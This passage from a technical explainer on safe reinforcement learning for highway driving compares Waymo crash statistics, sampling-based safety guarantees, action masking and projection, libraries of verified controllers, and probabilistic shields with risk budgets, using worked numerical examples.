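| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 201 | 24 | −88% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
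| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Nearly half of the total reduction comes from intersections, which motorways don't have. For front-to-rear, side-by-side, single-vehicle and follow-on crashes combined, the reduction is 66%. The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, the type that safe distances are meant to prevent. The figures include every crash regardless of fault, and a car that keeps a perfect distance can still be hit from behind, so this doesn't show that Waymo's cars follow too closely.

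Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph (40 km/h), compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparisons because it has driven only limited miles on them. It began offering freeway rides in Phoenix at the end of 2025, and its service was suspended for about two months in 2026. In August 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driverless freeway tests in Dallas. The four incidents around Phoenix can't be turned into a crash rate without the number of freeway miles driven there.

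A fleet of this size may soon have driven enough freeway miles for a useful comparison. If human drivers had as many serious crashes per mile on freeways as on city streets, Waymo would need about 14 million freeway miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. If they had half as many, it would need about 29 million. Fatal crashes are much rarer, and Waymo states that even its total mileage is too small for a statistically significant comparison of them. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need about 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse.

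## How could the learning agent be given enough freedom to overtake?

More testing strengthens a guarantee, but it doesn't give the agent any more room to act. In Krasowski and colleagues' method, the agent may choose only commands from

$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \mathbf{u}(x) \oplus \mathcal{E},$$

which means the safe controller's command plus any change in the expansion set. The safe command varies with the traffic, but the expansion set is the same small box in every state. On a highway, such a box would probably rule out overtaking. Krasowski and colleagues don't discuss lane changes, so this is an inference from their definition and not a result they published.

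### One steering command, two situations

Suppose the safe controller keeps the ego vehicle in the middle of the right lane and, for simplicity, that the steering command directly sets the car's sideways acceleration. For every metre the car is off centre, the controller accelerates it back at 1 m/s², with enough damping to prevent overshoot. The agent may add up to $e$ m/s² in either direction. If it always pushes left as hard as it can, the car settles $e$ metres left of centre, where the push and the correction cancel out.

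The lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m, so there is 1.7 m between the ego vehicle and a car alongside it in the left lane.

| Largest push | Left lane empty | Car alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s² | Car shifts 0.2 m and stays in its lane | 1.5 m of space left |
| 1 m/s² | Car shifts 1 m and straddles the line | 0.7 m of space left |
| 3.5 m/s² | Car reaches the left lane | Collision possible after 1.6 s |

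A car must move 3.5 m sideways to change lanes but only 1.7 m to hit a car alongside, so any box-shaped set that allows the lane change also allows the collision. Krasowski and colleagues mention that the set could have a different shape, which would let a designer link steering to speed. But any fixed shape has the same problem, because it doesn't depend on whether a car is alongside.

The random changes in step one would probably not reveal the danger. With a new change of up to 3.5 m/s² every 0.1 s, the standard deviation of the car's sideways shift is about 0.3 m, so a shift of 1.7 m is more than five standard deviations. The agent could learn by itself to move over only when the lane is empty, and would then have a good chance of passing step three. But it is rewarded only for progress, so it may not learn to check the lane.

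### A box that changes with the traffic

The simplest remedy is an expansion set $\mathcal{E}(x)$ that depends on the state. In the example, the agent could push with 3.5 m/s² when the left lane is clear and with 0.2 m/s² otherwise. If all cars drive at 120 km/h, "clear" could mean that the left lane has no car within 10 m ahead, the safe distance for an automated car, or within 33 m behind, the safe distance for a human with a one-second reaction time.

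The sampling guarantee still holds after this change, because its proof requires independent runs from one fixed distribution, and a fixed rule for the size of the box doesn't affect that. The designer would have to choose in advance the order in which to widen the boxes for different traffic conditions, so that the search can still stop at the first failure without a correction for repeated testing.

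However, the guarantee may be weak for the cases that matter. If a car approaches in the left lane in one run out of ten, 50 runs contain about five such cases. Even if none of the five fails, the failure rate in those cases could still be as high as 40% at the method's confidence level of 92.3%. The designer would need to test such cases separately.

Timing causes another problem. Suppose the ego vehicle is astride the line when a car comes within 33 m behind it in the left lane. The box shrinks, and the lane-keeping controller steers back to the right, where the old gap may have closed. To prevent this, the rule would have to predict the traffic for the whole manoeuvre before widening the box, which is the kind of online calculation the three-step method was meant to avoid.

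There is little experimental evidence for this remedy. The closest comes from *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which let an agent in the CARLA driving simulator change its steering by at most 0.2 per step, within a range of −0.5 to 0.5. The agent started to converge after about one million steps, about twice as fast as an agent that could choose any steering value in that range, and had a comparable success rate. However, the limits depend only on the car's own steering and do not guarantee safety.

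Their design also makes each choice relative to the current steering, so several small changes can add up to a sharp turn. In Krasowski and colleagues' method, the box returns to the safe controller's command at every step, so the agent's changes cannot build up in this way.

### Mapping the agent's output onto safe commands

A program can also compute the whole set of safe commands at each moment, instead of a box around one of them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of using such a set. Two of them appeared in the highway experiments, masking in the 2020 planner and projection onto the nearest safe command in Wang's safety layer. The third, replacement, replaces an unsafe command with a random safe one or with a fail-safe command, such as braking.

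Masking is easy when the agent picks from a short list. For continuous commands, the program has to rescale the agent's full range to fit the safe set. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, propose several ways to do this. Their ray mask uses

$$a^r = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a - c),$$

where $a$ is the agent's command and $c$ the centre of the safe set. The two $\lambda$ values are the distances from $c$ to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range, both measured in the direction of $a$.

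Suppose the agent can choose any acceleration from −4 to 4 m/s², but only values up to 1 m/s² are safe:

| Agent's command (m/s²) | Replacement | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | Random safe value or braking | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Random safe value or braking | 1 | 1 |

With projection, commands of 2 and 4 m/s² have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that one was closer to safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". A penalty for corrections, like the one Wang used for highway driving, makes the two rewards differ. The ray mask keeps all commands distinct, but it also changes some that were already safe, such as 0 m/s².

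Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues tested all three approaches on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small simulated drone, and none violated the safety specification. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest reward on average across five learning algorithms. Projection sometimes failed to find a solution because of small numerical errors. It also places commands on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves few safe commands at the next step. On a highway, a car using projection could end up following at the minimum distance and needing constant correction.

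Their mask did less well on the drone, but it could handle only box-shaped safe sets centred on the agent's full range. Stolz and colleagues removed this restriction and compared their masks with replacement, though not with projection. Their generator mask describes the safe set as a sum of line segments and lets the agent choose how far to go along each one. The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better within each row:

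| Task | No safety method | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal around an obstacle | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Drone in two dimensions | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Drone in three dimensions | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot with limited power | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

The masks clearly performed best on the first and last tasks and roughly matched replacement on the drone tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking works better when the safe set isn't too small. On average, the safe set covered 70% of the agent's range in the obstacle task and 25 to 28% in the drone tasks. If so, masking would work less well in dense traffic, where few commands are safe. But the pattern is uncertain, because the masks still easily performed best in the walking task, where only about 8% of commands were allowed.

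None of these tasks involves traffic. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues cite one driving comparison, by Brosowsky and colleagues, in which an agent learned a cruise control task slightly faster with masking than with projection. This is weak support for using masking in lane changes.

Lane changes are also difficult for the masks because the masks require a convex safe set, in which any command between two safe commands is also safe. Over a few seconds, a car can safely stay in its lane or move 3.5 m to the left, but moving half that distance would leave it driving on the line. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that separate safe sets are a problem and suggest agents that make both discrete and continuous choices. On a highway, the agent could first pick a lane and then a command from the safe set for that lane.

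If the program verifies every command in the set, masking guarantees worst-case safety within the model during both training and use, so the designer no longer needs test runs to prove it. However, the designer needs a model of traffic, not just a simulator.

### Choosing among several safe controllers

A designer could also build one safe controller for each lane and let the agent choose among them. Overtaking would then take two choices, one to move left and one to return. The 2020 highway planner already works much like this.

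Krasowski's dissertation describes a similar agent for ships on the open sea. The agent chooses among manoeuvres that comply with the collision rules, and an emergency controller takes over if another vessel breaks them. In simulated critical encounters, the agent avoided collisions and still reached its goal about as reliably. The result supports the design, but ships have more time and space than cars, so it provides little evidence of how the design would perform in dense traffic.

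Switching between two safe controllers can be unsafe. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 120 km/h. One controller brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 69 m to stop, and a more comfortable one brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 185 m. Each is safe if it has control from far enough away. But if the agent switches from the harder-braking controller to the more comfortable one when the queue is 100 m away, the car hits the queue at about 81 km/h.

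To prevent this, the designer finds a set of collision-free states for each controller that the car never leaves under that controller, whatever legal actions other drivers take. The program then allows a switch only if the car is already in the new controller's set. Between switches, the active controller keeps the car in its own set, so the car is always safe. In the example, the car is outside the comfortable controller's set at 100 m, so the program blocks the switch.

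For a lane change, the left-lane controller's set must include states in which the car is still in the right lane but can move over safely. If another car then appears from behind, the agent may switch back only if the right lane is still safe. Otherwise the left-lane controller completes the lane change, which it can do by construction. This solves the problem of the box shrinking halfway through a lane change.

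The sets are hard to compute because they move with the traffic. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep their basic safety proof valid for moving sets when using one common type of projection. Pek and Althoff's invariably safe states are a better starting point because their definition already depends on time.

If the controllers have only probabilistic guarantees, those guarantees don't carry over to the combined system. A controller that is safe in 95% of runs from randomly drawn states may fail much more often from the states in which the agent activates it. The designer can instead apply step three to the agent and all its controllers as one system. This takes the same number of runs however many controllers there are.

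Step one would also become more informative, because random steering changes almost never add up to a lane change, while choosing a lane at random every few seconds produces many. A library of controllers seems the most promising remedy for highways, both for this reason and because it lets a car overtake without a large box around any command. The agent could still make small adjustments within each lane.

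### Starting from a controller that can overtake

If the safe controller already changes lanes, the agent needs only a small box to improve those lane changes. Such a controller could come from synthesis or imitation learning, though Krasowski and colleagues used neither in their experiment.

Synthesis gives the stronger assurance but is difficult at this scale. One common approach divides the possible states into a finite grid. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues report that the preparation can take exponentially longer as the grid grows, so the approach suits only small problems. The distances and relative speeds of six neighbouring cars are twelve variables, and a grid with ten levels for each would have a trillion cells. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, another method, can handle safe sets of any shape but becomes impractical beyond about four state variables.

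Imitation learning scales better because a neural network can learn from recordings of human drivers. But human drivers aren't reliably safe. Only about 63% of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked kept the safe distance throughout. If an agent that copied these drivers perfectly had the same 63% chance of keeping the safe distance in each run, it would pass a 50-run test about once in ten billion attempts.

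The designer could train the network only on drivers who obeyed the rules. This removes bad examples but doesn't make the network safe, because it will still make small errors, and these can lead it into situations that no careful driver in the data had to handle. Krasowski writes that the initial controller may come from safe demonstrations but must be verifiable.

An imitated controller therefore can't be called safe until it passes a test, and even then it is safe only in the probabilistic sense. Calling it safe without qualification would require a proof or a verified safety layer that blocks its mistakes.

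The three-step guarantee applies to any initial controller that passes, so this remedy requires no change to the method. But whoever builds the controller must do most of the work, because a controller that is safe and overtakes well already meets both requirements, which Krasowski and colleagues describe as very hard on a highway.

### Computing time on the road

The three-step method needs little computing on the road because it does its safety checks in advance. A box that depends on simple traffic measurements would need very little more.

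Online verification has to predict the traffic repeatedly. At 120 km/h, a car travels 16 m on average while Wang and Althoff's highway layer runs once, and about 6 m while Pek and colleagues' system computes a fail-safe trajectory. Krasowski acknowledges that the online methods in her dissertation assume instantaneous computation. One of them, a projection method, ran in real time on a small model racing car, but she calls for more testing on complex systems that need faster decisions.

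The computing time also depends on how the program uses the safe set. Replacing an action with a fail-safe command requires only one safe command, while masking a list of actions requires checking every action on it. For continuous masks, most of the extra time goes into computing the safe set. Training in Stolz and colleagues' obstacle task took 16 to 19 times as long with the ray and generator masks as without a mask. In the walking task, where the safe set never changes, training with the generator mask took only 1.6 times as long.

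In the highway experiments, agents trained with a safety layer came to depend on it. This suggests that an agent trained behind a mask would fail step three if the mask were then removed to save computing time. An agent that passed without the mask could receive a probabilistic guarantee.

A library of verified controllers could need less computing than continuous verification, because the program has to check the car's state only when the agent wants to switch controllers. The proofs apply only if the agent leaves the controllers' commands unchanged. If it may adjust them, the designer has to verify each adjustment online or rely on test runs.

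## Can the risk be computed from a model of traffic instead of sampled?

Bouton and colleagues used a model of their junction, rather than test runs, to calculate which actions were safe enough for the agent to choose. This kind of safety layer is called a probabilistic shield. On a highway, it could in principle replace millions of test runs, but it would need a model that assigns a probability to everything other drivers might do.

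The model is a Markov decision process, with a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$. From it, a program computes two numbers. $V(s)$ is the lowest probability of a later violation that any way of driving can achieve from state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest it can achieve once the car has taken action $a$ there:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a),$$

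with $V = 1$ once a violation has happened. The shield allows an action only if $Q(s,a)$ is at or below a threshold.

### A lane change with three states

Suppose the ego vehicle is behind a lorry, astride the line, or in the left lane. A violation means breaking a safe distance, and the probabilities are invented:

| State | Action | Immediate risk | Otherwise leads to | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
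| Behind a lorry | Wait | 0% | Behind the lorry | 0% |
| Behind a lorry | Move out | 0% | Astride the line | 1% |
| Astride the line | Finish | 3% | Left lane | 3% |
| Astride the line | Go back | 1% | Behind the lorry | 1% |
| Left lane | Pass the lorry | 0% | Behind the next lorry | 0% |

Moving out has no immediate risk, but its $Q$ is 1% because the car must then finish overtaking or go back, and going back, the safer of the two, has a 1% risk. With a threshold of 0.5%, the car stays behind the lorry, and with 5% it may overtake. With 2%, the car may move out but not finish, so every attempt carries a 1% risk without getting the car past the lorry.

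### Why a limit on each step does not limit the trip

With the 5% threshold, the car may overtake every lorry it meets, at a risk of 3% each time. After ten lorries, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 26%. The shield applies the same threshold to the tenth lorry as to the first. Its calculation assumes that the car will drive as safely as possible from the next step on, but the agent doesn't have to.

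A different rule compares each action's risk with that of the safest action. It would be useless in the example, where waiting has no risk. Any risky action is infinitely riskier than waiting, so the shield blocks it whatever the setting. A highway usually offers a safe option too, so such a shield would probably never let the car overtake.

A shield that looks only a short way ahead can also miss later risk. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of runs ended in a violation, compared with none when the lookahead was 100 steps or more. At ten steps a second, 100 steps is ten seconds of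 driving, much longer than most of the planners above look ahead.

### A risk budget for the whole trip

The obvious repair is to give each trip a budget and subtract the risk as the car takes it. If $y(s)$ is the budget left in state $s$, the agent may take action $a$ only if it can give each next state a budget such that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,y(s') \leq y(s).$$

A violation uses a budget of 1, and every other state needs a budget of at least $V(s')$. Suppose the trip starts with 5%. Finishing the first overtaking manoeuvre uses 3%, which leaves $(0.05 - 0.03)/0.97$, or about 2.1%. That isn't enough for a second, so the car can overtake only one lorry per trip. The total risk stays below 5%, but an agent that uses its budget on the first lorry may miss its exit because it can't overtake the last one.

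In the example, a trip can continue without a violation in only one way. Real traffic branches, which causes a deeper problem. Suppose half of all trips take place in rain, the limit is 3%, and the agent has one chance per trip to take a 6% risk. An agent that takes the risk only in rain or only in dry weather has an overall risk of 3%, while one that always takes it has an overall risk of 6%. On a dry trip, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in rain. If it blocks the risk, it interferes with the agent that takes it only in dry weather, which is within the limit. If it allows the risk in both kinds of weather, the agent that always takes it exceeds the limit.

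*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. No shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every safe agent alone in all models. The problem disappears when the limit is exactly zero, which is an advantage of worst-case safety.

They settle in advance which risks count against the limit. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through choices the agent has made before, and adds each one to the shield only if even the worst agent the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. It must do this between runs because, as they show, extending the shield at every step of a run can allow unsafe agents.

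They compared the result with a shield that limits the risk each step may add. In each cell below, the first number is the probability of a violation and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The agent in all three tasks disregards safety:

| Task | States | Limit | Limit on each step | Limit on the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 797 | 1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.0% |
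| Drone delivery, small | 1,859 | 20% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% |
| Drone delivery, large | about 87,000 | 20% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% |

In the first two tasks, the step limit blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the permitted risk. In the third, the step limit blocked fewer choices than the shield with a guarantee, and the risk was lower. A step limit can therefore work, but a designer can't rely on it.

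### When the probabilities are unknown

These calculations need exact probabilities, which nobody has for traffic. Brorholt and colleagues assume only that the designer knows which transitions are possible. Their program estimates the probabilities while the agent trains and recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, an unshielded agent crashed in 99.2% of runs. With the learned shield, the crash rate fell to about 4%, about the same as with a shield computed from the true probabilities. But the agent earned less reward, 8.3 points compared with 19.9.

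The method would not be acceptable for training in a real car, because the agent ignores the shield and acts at random in one step out of twenty. A car that chose an action ten times a second would do this every two seconds on average. Brorholt and colleagues included the random steps because a shield built on a poor estimate blocks unfamiliar actions even when they are safe, and the agent would otherwise never learn that they are. Even after training, agents in an aircraft collision-avoidance task violated the distance rule in about 8% of runs when the threshold was 5%. In that task, the shield often found no action below the threshold and allowed the least dangerous ones instead.

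Collecting the data first makes a stronger guarantee possible. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample every action in every state of a simulator and calculate a range for each probability. Their shield carries a budget through the run and always uses the worst values in the ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every agent the shield admits stays within the limit, both during and after training. In their tests, they chose the ranges so that this holds with 95% confidence.

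They also prove that, for the model with these ranges, the shield allows every safe way of acting. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' result because the agent here must also declare how it divides its budget among the possible next states. In the rain example, it would have to commit to 6% in rain and 0% in dry weather, or the reverse, before it knew the weather.

They tested the shield on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pacman. With few samples, the agents were safe but earned little, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were too wide to build a shield. A shield based on single best estimates often earned more but broke the limit. Each measurement of safety used only 15 runs, too few to confirm a strict limit, so the guarantee depends on the proof.

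For cars, the data would more likely be recordings than simulator samples. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed dataset. For an action that appears $N$ times in a given state, their range extends

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

on either side of the estimate, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. In a small model with 50,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, $\delta$ is one in a million. A thousand recorded lane changes from the same state then give a range of ±8.5 percentage points, so the shield would have to treat a 1% risk as 9.5%. Narrowing the range to ±0.1 points would take about 7.3 million lane changes from that one state. The exact intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use are much better for rare events. If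 none of the thousand lane changes went wrong, the upper limit would be 1.4%. Galesloot and colleagues' shield also disregards risks already taken, so it limits the step and not the trip.

### Shields without a model

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, dispense with the model and let a neural network learn the lowest achievable future cost. Here the limit applies to the expected total cost of a run, with later costs discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If the network's estimate is never wrong by more than $\Delta$, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

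$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the bound on the excess cost is 2. If a violation costs 1 and ends the run, the expected cost can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. To keep the excess below 0.001, the network's error would have to stay below 0.000005 in every state, including rare ones. The proof that the method can find the best safe policy applies only where an action always has the same result, which is not true in traffic.

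The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. On two simulated running robots, it kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. In two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average stayed within the limit, but the spread across three training runs extended beyond it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) shields whole manoeuvres, which suits lane changes better than checking single steps. A network learns the probability that a manoeuvre will be safe from start to finish. The shield multiplies the agent's preference for each manoeuvre by this probability, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

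Ascari and colleagues tested the new shield in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where each manoeuvre takes the agent to the next intersection. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at every step of repeating its last move, a crude form of inertia. Compared with a single-step shield, the new shield reduced violations by 98% when the network had trained beforehand and by 75% when it learned along with the agent. This is the only driving experiment reported in these shielding papers, and it differs greatly from highway driving because the agent moves one cell at a time, the sensors are perfect, and the danger comes from pedestrians near a school. They name the more realistic CARLA simulator as a next step.

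Their shield also doesn't enforce a limit on risk. If an agent has a 90% probability of overtaking and a 10% probability of waiting, and overtaking is 97% safe, the shield lowers the probability of overtaking only to 89.7%. It makes manoeuvres that are almost certain to end badly, as in LogiCity, much less likely, but it barely changes the probability of manoeuvres with the small risks that matter on a highway.

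### How large would a highway model be?

A shield would need the same grid of a trillion ($10^{12}$) states as controller synthesis, with ten distances and ten relative speeds for each of six neighbouring vehicles. The grid leaves out the ego vehicle's speed and its distance to the exit. Storing one four-byte number for each of three actions in each state would take 12 terabytes. The model is more than ten million times as large as the largest one Heck and colleagues tested.

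The grid is still too coarse. Dividing a sensing range of 150 m into ten distances gives cells 15 m long, which is more than the 10 m safe distance for an automated car behind a leader when both travel at 120 km/h. Using 1 m cells raises the number of states to about $10^{19}$.

Coarse cells cause errors that a designer can keep on the cautious side but can't remove. If the model always assumes the worst position within a cell, it may treat the gap to each car as up to 15 m shorter than it is. The lane change at 120 km/h that needed 48 m between two cars could then need 78 m, or 2.3 s, and few gaps in dense traffic are that long. If the model uses an average position instead, its risk estimate can be wrong in either direction. Coarse cells also cause timing errors. A car that gains 10 m/s on the ego vehicle moves 1 m closer in each 0.1 s step, so the model gives it a 1 in 15 chance of entering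 the next cell. The model doesn't record how long the car has been in its cell, so the modelled car may cross two boundaries in two steps, which no real car could do.

Decomposition saves far more, because the risk of moving left depends mainly on the leader in the current lane and the two cars around the gap, which take only a million states to model. The program could also compute a separate risk for each neighbour, with 100 states apiece, and add them up. The sum is a valid upper limit if every risk assumes the same response by the ego vehicle, but not if each assumes the best response to that neighbour alone. For instance, the car can avoid a braking leader by braking and a tailgater by not braking, so both separate risks are zero, although the car can't do both. Computing all the risks for one fixed response, such as the braking of a verified cruise control, avoids this mistake but makes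 the result more cautious.

Any decomposition also leaves something out. For example, a car two lanes to the left isn't among the six neighbours, but it may be heading for the same gap.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

Recordings of traffic are the natural source for the model's probabilities, but they cover few of its states. The vehicles in highD drove about 45,000 km, which at typical speeds yields about 16 million readings at intervals of 0.1 s. Even if every reading showed a different state, the recordings would include at most one state in 60,000. The designer therefore has to assume that many states share the same probabilities, for example that drivers brake equally often whatever is happening two lanes away. These assumptions reduce the data the model needs, but the statistical ranges don't account for errors in them.

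Drivers also differ in ways that no camera records. Suppose 1% of drivers are distracted and don't react when a car merges ahead, while all others react within a second. If a model gives every driver a separate 1% chance of not reacting in each second, the chance of three seconds without a reaction comes out as one in a million. The true figure is 1%, because a driver who is distracted in the first second is still distracted in the third. The model needs a hidden variable for attention to correct this error, and the car can only estimate that variable from how the driver behaves.

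A simulator such as SUMO can supply as many samples as needed, but those samples would give precise probabilities only for simulated drivers. So a shield for highway driving could be mathematically correct and still allow too much risk with real drivers.

### Computing the risk or sampling it

A shield and Krasowski and colleagues' test of whole runs require different things:

| | Probabilistic shield | Sampling whole runs |
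|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Transition probabilities, or data to estimate them | A simulator and a safe controller |
| During training | Can block actions | No guarantee |
| What the guarantee covers | Every agent that obeys the shield | One finished controller |
| Main cost | Grows with the number of states | Grows as the permitted risk shrinks |

Sampling and shields can both handle rules that extend over time. Sampling does so easily, because a program can score any STL formula once a run is over. A shield needs extra states to track the car's progress through a rule. To enforce "restore the safe distance within three seconds of a cut-in" at ten steps a second, it needs a counter that goes up to 30, which makes the model up to about 30 times as large. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' robust shield covers rules of this kind, provided that a violation always shows within a finite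 time.

The shield's main advantage is that its guarantee still holds after the agent is retrained, since it doesn't depend on which agent is driving. It is also fast on the road because most of the calculation happens beforehand. Heck and colleagues' slowest shield answered about 700 queries a second on one processor core. For a highway today, though, sampling is more practical because it can use an existing simulator, while the shield needs a table of probabilities and no trustworthy one exists.

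### Adding probabilities to a worst-case layer

A designer can avoid modelling all of traffic by keeping a worst-case layer and using probabilities only for what that layer leaves out. One way is to have the layer rule out any overlap with a smaller area that contains a neighbouring car with high probability, instead of with every place the car could legally reach.

The probability that a car stays in its predicted set has to be very high. With six neighbours and a new prediction every 0.4 s, a ten-minute trip involves 9,000 such sets. To keep the chance that any car leaves its set below 1%, each set can fail only about once in 900,000 predictions. The 99% per step in Udatha and colleagues' merging controller is far too low, since the 1% chance of failure it allows at each step adds up to 100% after one second.

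The other approach keeps the worst-case sets unchanged. The layer first removes every action that could cause a collision with drivers who obey the rules. A shield then limits the risk from drivers who break them. Suppose that in one lane change out of 10,000, the driver behind illegally speeds up to close the gap, and that one such case in a hundred ends in a collision. Each lane change has a risk of one in a million, so a trip budget of five in a million allows five lane changes. If the estimate is ten times too low, the real risk of those five is ten times the budget, but the proof for law-abiding traffic still holds.

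This second design seems better for a highway because its model needs probabilities only for rule violations and their consequences. Gressenbuch and Althoff's networks could supply some of these probabilities, but they forecast unnecessary hard braking poorly, so a designer would have to rely on long-run averages for it.
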